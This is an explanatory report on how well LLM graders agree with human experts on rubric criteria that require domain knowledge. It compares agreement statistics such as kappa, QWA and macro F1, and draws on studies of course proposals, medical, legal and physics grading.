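# Agreement between LLM graders and human experts on criteria that require domain knowledge

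## What does it mean for an LLM grader to agree with a human expert?

An LLM grader, also called an LLM judge, autorater or autograder, is a large language model that scores a text against criteria written by people. A criterion is a single requirement, such as "the research question is precise", and a rubric is the full list of criteria with the meaning of each score. To check a grader, researchers usually ask human experts to score some of the same texts and then measure how closely the two sets of scores match. Several studies find that the scores match less closely on criteria that require specialised knowledge. This finding is hard to interpret because human experts often disagree with one another on those criteria too.

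*Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) collects research proposals from a bachelor's course in computer science. In one, a student wanted to improve AI predictions of how cancer patients respond to treatment by including data on the tissue around the tumour. The draft described aims and expected benefits but contained no explicit research question. Under the rubric's "Teaser (RQ)" criterion, a proposal earns 0 if it has no research question, 1 if the question is vague or otherwise weak, and 2 if it is clear, precise and fits the problem. One instructor gave the draft 1 and another gave it 0. Among the models, GPT-5.2 gave 0, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 1, and Llama 3.3 gave 2, with the justification that the student had formulated the question clearly.

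Grader-expert agreement is how closely a model's scores match instructors' scores across many drafts. Expert-expert agreement is how closely two instructors' scores match when they score the same drafts independently.

Some rubrics use yes-or-no criteria instead of graded scores like these. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality separately, from atomic rubrics, which break quality down into yes-or-no statements. Medical benchmarks mostly use atomic rubrics, and the grader marks each criterion "met" or "not met". The type of rubric affects the arithmetic below.

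### What the grades are for

Benchmarks are one large use of LLM graders, and if the grader is systematically wrong, the benchmark's ranking of models is wrong too. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses an LLM grader to decide which criteria a model's answer to a clinical case meets. To validate the grader, three senior physicians judged the same criteria in 159 cases, without seeing the grader's verdicts or one another's.

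Grades also serve as training signals. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a scheme in which the model being trained writes an answer, a grader scores it on each criterion, and the weighted sum of those scores becomes the reward. The choice of grader therefore affects the trained model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and science rubrics with five different LLM graders, and the trained models' scores varied substantially with the grader.

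LLM scores are also used in ordinary marking. An instructor on the *Exposía* course needs one to two hours to grade a proposal on all 36 criteria, and more than 400 students took part in its second year. For 84 of the 162 drafts in that year's data, the instructors could see scores proposed by an LLM before deciding their own. Zyska and colleagues recommend using LLM scores only to support a human marker.

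### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same score. It is simple to understand but easy to inflate. If an expert marks 90 of 100 answers "met", a grader that marks every answer "met" without reading them reaches 90% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach if each handed out verdicts at random in their usual proportions:

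$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The grader that always answers "met" has $p_o = p_e = 0.90$, so its kappa is 0.

Now take two raters who both read the answers. Each marks 90 of 100 "met". They agree on 84: 82 that both mark "met" and 2 that both mark "unmet". Chance alone would give $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so

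$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

Suppose instead that each rater marks 50 of the answers "met", and that they again agree on 84, 42 as "met" and 42 as "unmet". Expected agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.34/0.50 = 0.68. The raters agree equally often in both cases, but kappa is higher here because the verdicts are more evenly split between "met" and "unmet".

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if all the scores were pooled and paired at random. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Unlike kappa, it can handle more than two raters. On ordered scales, it can also treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. For two raters giving yes-or-no verdicts, the two statistics are almost the same. In this report, "chance-corrected agreement" refers to either statistic.

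Medical studies often report macro F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is twice the number of answers that both raters mark "met", divided by the total number of "met" marks from the two raters. F1 for "unmet" is calculated the same way, and macro F1 is the average of the two, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. Macro F1 is the same whichever rater serves as the reference, as *LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, notes. In the lopsided case above, F1 is 0.91 for "met" and only 0.20 for "unmet", which average to 0.56. The clinical reasoning benchmark uses macro F1 as its primary measure because its criteria were "met" less than half the time.

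Zyska and colleagues rely on quadratic weighted agreement (QWA) to compare instructors with each other. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the two scores for item $i$, $N$ the number of items, and $\Delta$ the distance from the lowest to the highest possible score. Then

$$\text{QWA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - \left(\frac{x_i - y_i}{\Delta}\right)^2\right]$$

Under QWA, an exact match scores 1, a mismatch across the whole scale scores 0, and smaller mismatches score in between. Research on essay scoring often uses quadratic weighted kappa, which applies similar weights but also corrects for chance agreement, as QWA does not. On a yes-or-no criterion, QWA equals percent agreement.

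Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed the last measure, binned Jensen-Shannon divergence, in *Beyond correlation*. They object to any use of alpha between people and machines, because alpha treats raters as interchangeable, whereas here the human scores are supposed to be the standard. Chance correction also assumes that mistakes are roughly random, but a language model tends to repeat its mistakes. Their measure sorts the items into bins by median human score, compares the distribution of all the human scores with that of the machine's scores in each bin, and averages the results, weighted by bin size. A value of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. The measure doesn't need a single correct score for each item, so it suits criteria on which experts legitimately differ.

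Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can miss a few bad mismatches on individual items because it aggregates scores. A grader could even assign the right mix of scores within a bin to the wrong texts and still get a perfect 0.

The table shows all six measures for the two invented cases. For the divergence, the first rater is the expert and the second is the grader.

| Measure | Each rater marks 90 of 100 "met" | Each rater marks 50 of 100 "met" |
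|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Macro F1 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| QWA | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Binned Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The divergence hardly changes because each bin is weighted by its size. In the lopsided case, it is about 0.05 among the 90 answers the expert passed and 0.61 among the 10 the expert failed, but the larger bin gets 90% of the weight in the average.

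### When almost every answer gets the same score

Whether 0.11 fairly describes the first pair of raters depends on what the grades are for. The two raters give the same estimate of how many answers pass, which is enough if that estimate is the aim. They do badly if the aim is to find the failures, because both raters failed only 2 of the 18 answers that at least one of them failed.

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa in 1990, and it appears regularly in work on LLM graders. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports an extreme case in which ratings of one quality of the summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of LLM graders, introduces the term "kappa deflation"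 for the difference between percent agreement and kappa. In the worked example, the deflation is 0.73 for the lopsided pair and 0.16 for the even one.

Kappa is normally somewhat lower than percent agreement, even when neither verdict dominates. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.512. Those figures imply an expected chance agreement of 0.50, which is what an even split of yes-or-no verdicts produces. The even split is also why macro F1 equaled percent agreement, at 0.756. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a dataset with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 as a case where one category dominates, but those figures imply an expected chance agreement of about 0.51. If the verdicts were yes-or-no, they were probably split fairly evenly, so skew would explain little of the gap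 between agreement and kappa.

Zyska and colleagues conclude that QWA is the most informative measure for heavily skewed criteria. Their data show why they distrust alpha for such criteria, where a couple of drafts can make the difference between a chance-level alpha and a respectable one. Two instructors graded each of 55 drafts. On "Template used", which asks whether the student used the required document template, QWA was 0.96 and alpha was −0.01. On "Number of pages", QWA was 0.98 and alpha was 0.66. The published percentages imply that, for the template, each round of grading failed one draft, but not the same one, and that, for the page count, both rounds failed one particular draft and one round failed a second.

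That is a good reason not to read much into the −0.01, but the 0.96 isn't impressive either, since a grader that passed every draft unread would have scored at least as well. With so few failures, the data barely test whether anyone can spot one. Fixed thresholds for kappa are also unreliable, because the same pair of raters could fall into different bands on an easy set of answers and a mixed one. *AdversaBench* (2026), a system for finding prompts on which models fail, repeats a common rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.8 is strong and one between 0.6 and 0.8 is moderate.

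### When criteria have scales of different length

QWA values are hard to compare across scales of different lengths, because a one-step mismatch gets more credit on a longer scale. Such a mismatch scores $1 - (1/2)^2 = 0.75$ on a 0-1-2 scale but 0 on a 0-1 scale, where one step spans the whole scale. If two raters differ by one step on 40 of 100 texts and agree on the rest, their QWA is 0.90 on the 0-1-2 scale and 0.60 on the 0-1 scale.

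Two neighbouring criteria in *Exposía* show the effect in real scores. "Teaser (RQ)", from the example at the start, is scored from 0 to 2 and has a QWA of 0.85 between instructors. "RQ Limitation", which is about whether the research question is narrow enough for a bachelor's thesis, is scored from 0 to 1 and has a QWA of 0.58. Alpha is nearly the same for both, at 0.15 and 0.17. The instructors may well have differed more often on "Teaser (RQ)", despite its higher QWA. If all the mismatches on it were one step apart, they gave different scores to about 60% of the drafts, compared with 42% for "RQ Limitation".

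The pattern holds across the rubric. Zyska and colleagues also had LLMs grade 31 of the 36 criteria. Among these 31, instructors agree with each other more on the ten criteria scored 0-1-2 than on the 21 scored 0-1 when agreement is measured by QWA (an average of 0.84 versus 0.73), but less when it is measured by alpha (0.14 versus 0.22).

Unlike QWA, binned divergence tends to make graders look worse on longer scales, because a grader has more ways to miss a distribution over three scores than a distribution over two. When the models scored all the criteria in a single prompt, GPT-5.2's divergence from the instructors was 0.05 on the 0-1 criteria and 0.10 on the 0-1-2 criteria. Llama 3.3's was 0.14 and 0.24. Five of the seven models had higher divergence on the 0-1-2 criteria, and the other two had the same divergence on both.

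So comparing two groups of criteria is only safe if they have a similar mix of scales. This includes comparisons by expertise level, a label for how much specialised knowledge a criterion demands. If the criteria that need an expert have shorter scales, their QWA will be lower even if the raters make one-step mismatches just as often as on other criteria.

### Where the fault may lie

If the scales are comparable and the scores are reasonably spread, but agreement is still lower on the criteria that require expertise, none of the six measures identifies the cause.

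The tumour proposal shows the difficulty on a single draft. Llama 3.3's score of 2 looks like a plain error, since both instructors noticed that a clear research question was missing. The choice between 0 and 1 is less obvious. GPT-5.2 matched one instructor and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the other, so the two models have the same percent agreement with the instructors on this draft despite giving different scores. The criterion reserves 0 for a proposal with no research question and 1 for a proposal with a weak one, but it doesn't cover a proposal that states an aim from which a reader could infer a question. One more sentence in the criterion might have brought everyone to the same score, or the instructors might still have differed over how lenient to be.

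Readers can also mistake a property of the texts for a property of the grader. Zhu (2026) demonstrated this in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* with KR-20, which measures how consistently the yes-or-no items on a checklist rank a set of answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 180 short science answers on ten items each, and KR-20 came to 0.52. The correct verdicts, which Zhu knew because he had built the answers, also gave 0.52, so anyone who took that figure as the model's reliability would have rated a perfect grader just as low. KR-20 uses no human scores and does not measure agreement, but kappa and alpha also depend on which answers are in the set.

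Agreement between a grader and an expert can fall for at least three reasons. The grader may lack the knowledge that the criterion calls for, in which case a more knowledgeable model would help. The criterion may leave its standard unstated, so that even a knowledgeable grader and a knowledgeable expert interpret it differently, in which case rewriting the criterion would help. Or the experts may disagree among themselves, in which case a grader could raise its score by imitating whichever expert supplied the reference, without its grades becoming any more correct. Many studies try to account for disagreement among experts by comparing grader-expert agreement with expert-expert agreement, but equal figures on the two can also be misleading.

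## How is the expertise that a criterion demands defined?

For *Exposía*, two of the dataset's co-authors gave each criterion in the rubric one of three expertise levels. Level 0, "formal", is for largely objective checks that require no academic or expert knowledge. Level 1, "academic", is for judgments that a reader can make by following the text, without expertise in the field, such as whether it is clear and coherent and makes basic sense as research. Level 2, "expert", is for judging whether the reasoning is sound and adequate by the standards of the discipline.

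The table paraphrases some of the score descriptions that Zyska and colleagues gave the instructors. "SOTA" stands for "state of the art", meaning existing research.

| Level | Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of pages | Motivation and approach exceed three pages | Three pages or fewer | |
| 0 | Bibliography Consistency | Mixed citation styles | One style, entries essentially complete | |
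| 1 | Language quality | Many errors | Few errors, clear sentences | No errors, consistent terminology |
| 1 | SOTA Weaknesses | No mention of weaknesses | Superficial or unclear mention | Clear and precise explanation |
| 1 | Methodology Relevance | Unclear why the method is relevant | Clear why it is relevant and how it helps answer the question | |
| 2 | Relevance of theoretical framework | Theory irrelevant or unconnected to the topic | Clear how the theory relates to the topic and supports the question | |
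| 2 | Methodology Difficulties | No mention of practical difficulties | Clear account of difficulties, with solutions | |
| 2 | Key literature | Does not fit the topic | Fits the topic | Fits, and most of it is highly relevant |

Of the 36 criteria, 6 are at level 0, 22 at level 1 and 8 at level 2. Zyska and colleagues withheld five of them from the LLM graders. Three were formal checks (the template, the page count and the student's details), excluded because a grader would need the finished PDF, and two were level 1 criteria for exceptional bonuses and penalties. The LLM graders therefore received 3 criteria at level 0, 20 at level 1 and 8 at level 2.

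The levels also differ in their scales. Eight of the 20 remaining level 1 criteria are scored from 0 to 2, compared with two of the eight at level 2 and none of the three at level 0. QWA is more lenient on longer scales, so it slightly inflates agreement at level 1.

Students on the course also reviewed each other's drafts, and instructors graded those reviews on another 24 criteria. Five of these are at level 2 and the rest at level 1.

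### Where the labels look arbitrary

The two "relevance" criteria in the table are nearly the same test, applied to theory and to method, yet the theory criterion is at level 2 and the method criterion is at level 1. Deciding whether a method suits a research question probably takes at least as much training as deciding whether a theory does. Two criteria about feasibility are also at different levels. "RQ Limitation", on the scope of the research question, is at level 2, while "Schedule Realistic Relevance", on whether the student could do the planned work in the time, is at level 1.

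The "Clarity" criterion for reviews is at level 2, even though Zyska and colleagues name clarity in their definition of level 1. A review earns full marks if it is well structured, easy to understand and precise about which passages it refers to, and judging these qualities does not obviously require an expert.

Some of these choices make more sense if level 1 only requires checking that the proposal contains something. A lay reader can see whether a student has explained why the method is relevant, but only someone who knows the field can tell whether the explanation is right. Similarly, if a student clearly explained three weaknesses that existing systems don't have, a reader without expertise would give full marks for "SOTA Weaknesses". But an instructor could mark "Methodology Difficulties", at level 2, just as superficially, by looking for a passage on difficulties and solutions. So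 the level of a criterion depends on how deeply the grader is supposed to check, which the score descriptions mostly don't specify.

Each criterion also keeps the same expertise level whatever the draft is about. The same rubric covers the course's three topics, which are holographic assistants, teaching agents built on LLMs, and generative AI in healthcare. Judging the theoretical framework takes some knowledge of cancer for the tumour proposal, but not for a proposal for a holographic museum guide.

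Zyska and colleagues don't report how often the two co-authors chose the same level, or whether they worked independently. Instructors piloted the criteria on old proposals before the course, but they were checking the wording and whether they could assess each criterion. Only eight criteria are at level 2, so moving two or three of them could noticeably change the average for that level. It would take little effort to have several more instructors label the 36 criteria independently and then compute a kappa for the labels.

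### Knowledge, opinion and difficulty

Perfectly reliable labels would still leave a problem, because the definition of level 0 combines two properties: the check takes no special knowledge, and it is largely objective. Further up the scale, a grader needs more knowledge but also has more room for opinion. The two properties can come apart, as these examples illustrate:

| | Little room for opinion | Much room for opinion |
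|---|---|---|
| **Little knowledge needed** | Is the proposal within the page limit? | Does a letter of condolence strike the right tone? |
| **Specialised knowledge needed** | Is this the standard dose of the drug for a child of this weight? | Is the theoretical framework relevant to the research topic? |

The standard dose of a drug is settled, and a grader can know it or look it up. If the grader and a pharmacist disagree about it, one of them has made a mistake. Almost anyone can judge the tone of a letter, but two readers can disagree about whether a sentence is warm or presumptuous without either being wrong.

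The *Exposía* scheme has no natural place for the drug dose, which would be level 2 for knowledge and level 0 for objectivity. Its level 0 criteria belong in the top left cell and its level 2 criteria mostly in the bottom right, so the two levels differ in both knowledge and opinion. If agreement is lower at level 2, we can't tell from the labels alone whether knowledge or opinion is responsible.

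How much readers disagree about tone depends on the texts. Instructors who graded the tone of student reviews reached a QWA of 0.98, but 92% of their scores were the maximum, which left little room for disagreement. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper on an open-source framework for LLM grading, compared two sets of labels for 50 synthetic chatbot conversations. Kappa was 0.87 for how natural the reply sounded and 0.62 for its factual accuracy. The first figure gives partial credit for near misses and the second doesn't, so they aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that readers always disagree more about style than about facts.

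*Exposía* can't separate knowledge from opinion, but *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) offers some evidence. It replaced generic criteria with ones that drew on knowledge of the field, then measured how closely LLM graders agreed with one another. Agreement rose by 0.27 for academic writing and 0.22 for education but fell by 0.06 for literature, where criteria such as "Suspense" were replaced by ones such as "Atmospheric Dread Construction". Finance and politics, which mix codified standards with matters of judgment, were in between. One explanation in the paper is that the added knowledge brought out differences of taste in literature. But the drop is small, and the paper also suggests that deep flaws are harder to detect than surface polish, which could lower agreement even among graders with the same taste.

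Difficulty is thus a third property, and it doesn't always go with the other two. Checking a long bibliography for consistency takes little expertise but is fiddly. GPT-5.2 agreed with the instructors less on that level 0 criterion than on any level 2 criterion, apparently because it failed most of the bibliographies that instructors had passed during the course. People make mistakes on formal criteria too. Every *Exposía* draft had the required name, date and student number, yet one instructor's errors made the two rounds of grading differ on a fifth of the drafts.

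Criteria from the same field can also vary widely in difficulty. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade answers to college chemistry questions and compared its verdicts with those of human graders. Kappa was 0.90 on whether a student had named the correct type of hybrid orbital, but −0.39 on whether a student had "partially" explained how potential energy relates to ionization energy. On that second criterion, Gemini matched the human verdict for only 5 of 32 answers.

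Both criteria require some chemistry, so a lack of chemical knowledge seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The rubric has a separate criterion for a full explanation, worth about twice as much, and the human graders probably gave credit for one or the other but not both. Gemini judged each criterion in isolation, so it may have counted full explanations as partial ones too. If so, stating in the criterion that the two are mutually exclusive would have removed much of the disagreement.

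### Other ways of sorting criteria

A simpler approach is to look at who wrote the criterion. Chen and colleagues note that 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria in the medical benchmark HealthBench, so by this test all of them are expert-level. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared criteria from domain experts, lay users and LLMs, and found that experts wrote different criteria, which went well beyond the details of the prompt. In nutrition, for example, they drew on dietary science and knowledge of how to change people's behaviour.

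Writing a criterion and applying it can take different amounts of knowledge. For example, a physician might write that an answer should warn adults against taking more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day. Writing this criterion takes medical knowledge, but a careful lay reader can check an answer against it.

Graders' qualifications also don't reliably show what expertise a criterion demands. Junior instructors, who were master's students, graded 43 of the 55 *Exposía* drafts during the course, including on the level 2 criteria. When instructors regraded the drafts afterwards, senior staff graded 47 of them.

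Many rubrics sort criteria by the aspect of the text they concern. HealthBench, for instance, has separate axes for accuracy and communication quality. Accuracy presumably takes more knowledge to judge than clarity, which could make LLM graders agree less with experts on accuracy. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that agreement depended on the field as well as the aspect. On accuracy, the LLM agreed more with mental health specialists than with dietitians. Instructing the LLM to act as an expert slightly improved its overall agreement with the mental health specialists but noticeably reduced their agreement on clarity.

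Rao and Callison-Burch sorted criteria by importance and by wording. They used ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 yes-or-no criteria, each weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (core finding). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both judged answers from three research systems, which produced 2,793 pairs of verdicts. To sort by wording, they grouped criteria by keywords, and a criterion could belong to several groups.

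| Criteria | Pairs of verdicts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,793 | 21.5% |
| Weight 1, nice to have | 990 | 25.8% |
| Weight 2, supporting | 1,422 | 19.1% |
| Weight 3, core | 381 | 19.2% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
| Quantitative | 30 | 36.7% |

Importance seems to be a poor stand-in for expertise, since the two graders disagreed most on the least important criteria. The pattern also depends on the measure of agreement. For Gemini DeepResearch, the strongest of the three systems, raw agreement rose from 73.0% on nice-to-have criteria to 77.2% on core ones, while kappa fell from 0.42 to 0.31. The verdicts must have been more one-sided on the core criteria, probably because the system met most of them.

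The wording of a criterion looks more promising. Critical-analysis criteria, which cover matters such as strengths and limitations, had a disagreement rate of 27.9%, compared with 20.0% for all other criteria combined. The rate for quantitative criteria was even higher, but it came from only ten criteria, each judged for three systems. Depth criteria sound as open to opinion as critical-analysis criteria, but their rate was among the lowest, though there were only 28 of them.

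These figures compare two models and include no human verdicts, so they can't show which model was right. In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini marked the criterion "met" and Claude marked it "unmet", so much of the disagreement may come from how strict each model is. Judging whether an answer adequately discusses a method's limitations takes some knowledge of the method, but it also requires deciding how much discussion is enough.

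## Does agreement fall on expert-level criteria in medicine, law and science?

*Exposía* covers a single course in computer science. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* was an early test of how well an LLM grader agrees with experts in other fields. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues released it in October 2024 and published it in 2025. They wrote 25 questions for a dietitian and 25 for a mental health professional, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answer to each question in their own field. GPT-4, the grader, compared the same pairs of answers.

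GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians on 64% of the pairs and with the psychologists on 60%. Telling it to act as an expert raised these figures to 68% and 64%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. Random choice would agree with an expert half the time, so GPT-4's agreement with the experts was roughly midway between chance and the experts' agreement with one another.

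These figures come from few questions. The grader's percentages are all multiples of four, as they would be with 25 questions if the experts' choices on each question were pooled into one verdict. If so, the instruction to act as an expert changed the result on only one question in each field. Pooling would also raise the grader's agreement rate, because a pooled verdict is usually easier to match than an individual expert's.

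Szymanski and colleagues also recruited ten lay people per field, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 80% of the same pairs of answers. This is the study's best evidence that expertise mattered, because the answers and the grader were the same for lay people and experts.

The experts and GPT-4 also compared each pair on two narrower questions, which fell into five categories. The table shows how often they agreed, first when GPT-4 was given the plain prompt and then when it was told to act as an expert.

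| Category | Psychologists | Dietitians |
|---|---|---|
| Professional standards | 64%, 73% | 80%, 80% |
| Accuracy | 80%, 80% | 56%, 67% |
| Clarity | 70%, 40% | 55%, 60% |
| Personalisation | 67%, 67% | 56%, 44% |
| Educational context | 60%, 70% | 55%, 45% |

GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians most on professional standards and much less on clarity, so agreement doesn't fall steadily as the categories become more technical. However, each agreement figure probably rests on about ten questions, and the categories mix technical and non-technical questions. "Clarity" includes a question about whether the answer meets a dietitian's standards for applying knowledge, and "professional standards" includes one about which answer is more encouraging.

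The written explanations suggest one reason GPT-4 and the experts disagreed on clarity. GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted answers short enough for a client to absorb. One psychologist worried that too much information could distress a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

### Newer graders on research plans

Models newer than GPT-4 do not necessarily agree better with experts. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) tested several on a similar task. For each of 100 goals, three machine learning experts compared two research plans, one from a small language model and one from the same model after further training. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of experts on the better plan 75.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 50.0%.

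The experts and models also compared the plans on five criteria. The table gives percent agreement with the expert majority, followed by Cohen's kappa.

| Criterion | GPT-5-Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses requirements | 83.6%, 0.33 | 83.8%, 0.26 | 78.0%, −0.09 |
| Soundness | 80.5%, 0.32 | 77.3%, 0.03 | 69.6%, 0.05 |
| Clear to execute | 65.8%, 0.33 | 50.0%, 0.09 | 64.1%, 0.22 |
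| Feasibility | 70.9%, 0.23 | 62.8%, 0.16 | 73.3%, 0.20 |
| Predicted outcomes | 78.6%, 0.41 | 75.6%, 0.01 | 55.4%, −0.05 |

Goel and colleagues note that agreement is generally higher on more objective criteria, such as whether a plan addresses the requirements (78% to 84%), than on subjective ones, such as whether it is clear how to carry it out (50% to 66%). Most of that gap arises because verdicts were more one-sided on requirements, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Experts preferred the trained model's plan 77% of the time on requirements and 44% on clarity. GPT-5's figures imply chance agreement of 76% on requirements and 49% on clarity. Its kappa is the same on both criteria, Claude's is higher on clarity, and only Gemini's is lower on clarity.

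Agreement is also not lowest on the criteria that seem to need the most expertise. Judging soundness means noticing confounders and competing hypotheses, and judging predicted outcomes means forecasting which plan would lead to better research. GPT-5 agreed with the experts about as well on these two criteria as on requirements, or better. Its kappa for overall preference has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be noise.

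Agreement between models falls on guidelines that require interpretation, even after correction for chance. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude checked plans against yes-or-no guidelines in machine learning, medicine and other sciences. Kappa between pairs of models was 0.57 to 0.63 on whether a plan covered everything in a rubric item, but only 0.20 to 0.35 on whether it had overlooked flaws or gave a convincing rationale. No experts took part in this comparison, so it doesn't show which model was right.

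Experts graded the machine learning plans against the individual rubric items, and the models were much stricter than the experts. The models agreed with the expert majority on 89% to 98% of the items it failed, but on only 22% to 49% of the items it passed. The experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly, but under the study's grading prompt, an item fails if the relevant part of the plan is vague, poorly justified or deficient in any of five other ways.

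### Physics exams

Instructors can find the same criteria difficult. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), four physics instructors and GPT-4o scored handwritten answers to a question about a stone thrown from a library roof. In the first round, they scored ten answers on six skills, rating each skill from 0 to 3.

The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. A value of 1 means that the raters agree perfectly. The version here describes the average score of all the raters, so it normally rises when another rater joins, even if that rater is no better than the rest. If four raters have an ICC of $R$, adding a fifth who is equally consistent with them should give

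$$R_5 = \frac{5R}{4 + R}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the instructors' figures.

| Skill | Four instructors | Instructors and GPT-4o | Expected with a fifth instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising constant acceleration | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Choosing projectile equations | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Converting vectors | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Extracting information from the problem | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
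| Identifying the relevant principles | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Carrying out the mathematics | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that agreement is higher on well-defined concepts than on extended procedures and interpretive judgments. This is true of the instructors as well as the model. On the three skills with low agreement, GPT-4o agreed with the instructors about as much as another instructor would have. On the three skills where the instructors agreed with each other, it agreed with them slightly less than another instructor would have.

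All six skills require some physics or mathematics, so this isn't a comparison of expert and lay criteria. The difficulty seems to be partial credit. The rubric didn't specify how much credit a student should get for choosing the right equation and then making two algebraic slips, so raters had to decide for themselves.

For the second round, the instructors rewrote the rubric as a checklist of specific steps and scored ten other answers. The ICC for their total scores rose from 0.88 to 0.94. With GPT-4o included, the ICC rose from 0.89 to between 0.90 and 0.92, depending on a setting that controls how random the model's output is. The students differed between rounds, so the checklist may not explain all of the increase.

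Agreement was still lowest on one of the four problem-solving skills, where the instructors' ICC was 0.60. Adding a fifth instructor would have been expected to raise it to 0.65, but adding GPT-4o lowered it to between 0.43 and 0.46, so on this skill the model disagreed with the instructors more than they disagreed with each other.

### When the criterion contains the answer

Agreement hardly falls on some professional work. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 200 tasks from ten sectors, including healthcare, law, engineering and finance. An AI agent receives files such as radiographs, circuit diagrams or contracts, and usually has to produce a finished document. Professionals with at least five years' experience wrote the tasks and their 14,284 yes-or-no criteria.

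Three experts and GPT-6 Luna graded one AI-made result for each of 50 tasks. On average, two experts agreed on 99.8% of criteria, while the model and an expert agreed on 96.2%, with a kappa of 0.91. The model's verdict differed from that of the expert majority on 3.8% of criteria. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the majority failed and failed 2.1% of those that the majority passed.

These criteria state the expected value, the tolerance or the required property. The experts received the original files, but GPT-6 Luna didn't. It could still check a figure derived from a radiograph, because the person who wrote the criterion had already read the radiograph. As with the rule about the maximum dose of paracetamol, a grader may not need expertise to apply such a criterion, although it takes an expert to write it.

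The model's mistakes fit this explanation, because they were mostly failures to read carefully. It sometimes gave credit for a figure that appeared in the document but wasn't the final answer, or overlooked a missing label. It also rejected equivalent wording that experts accepted. The test covered only criteria with a weight of at least 3 out of 5, so it provides little evidence about minor formatting checks. It included a reasonable mix of passes and failures, so easy passes don't explain the high agreement.

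Yes-or-no criteria don't always work this well. When Arora, Wei and colleagues introduced HealthBench in May 2025, they compared graders' verdicts with physicians' on whether answers met medical criteria. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709, and in five of the benchmark's seven themes it scored higher than the average physician did on the same measure. The themes are situations, such as emergencies or questions that lack context, and each mixes different kinds of criteria, so the comparison can't show whether agreement fell as more expertise was needed. It does suggest that physicians found many of the verdicts difficult too, as does the modest agreement between the two physicians who judged the Japanese adaptation.

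Law gives a similar result. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 649 Chinese legal questions with 12,337 criteria written by legal experts. Three experts graded answers from six models to 50 of the questions. The LLM grader, Qwen3.6-27B, matched an expert on 79.4% of criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.589. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so a skew toward one verdict can't explain the disagreement.

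The criteria in *LEXRUBRIC*, much like those in *MKA*, are supposed to be objective and to contain everything needed to apply them, but they can still leave room for dispute. In one published example, three creditors have claims on the same car, and one criterion requires an answer to cite Article 456 of the Civil Code and to state that a repairer's lien comes first. The model's answer stated the rule without citing the article and received no credit. A lawyer who cared more about the rule than the article number might have given it some credit. The benchmark's own guidelines advise against combining a citation with another requirement.

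The legal benchmark used a much smaller grader, and the two studies differ in language and subject matter, so we can't attribute the whole difference between 96% and 79% to the criteria.

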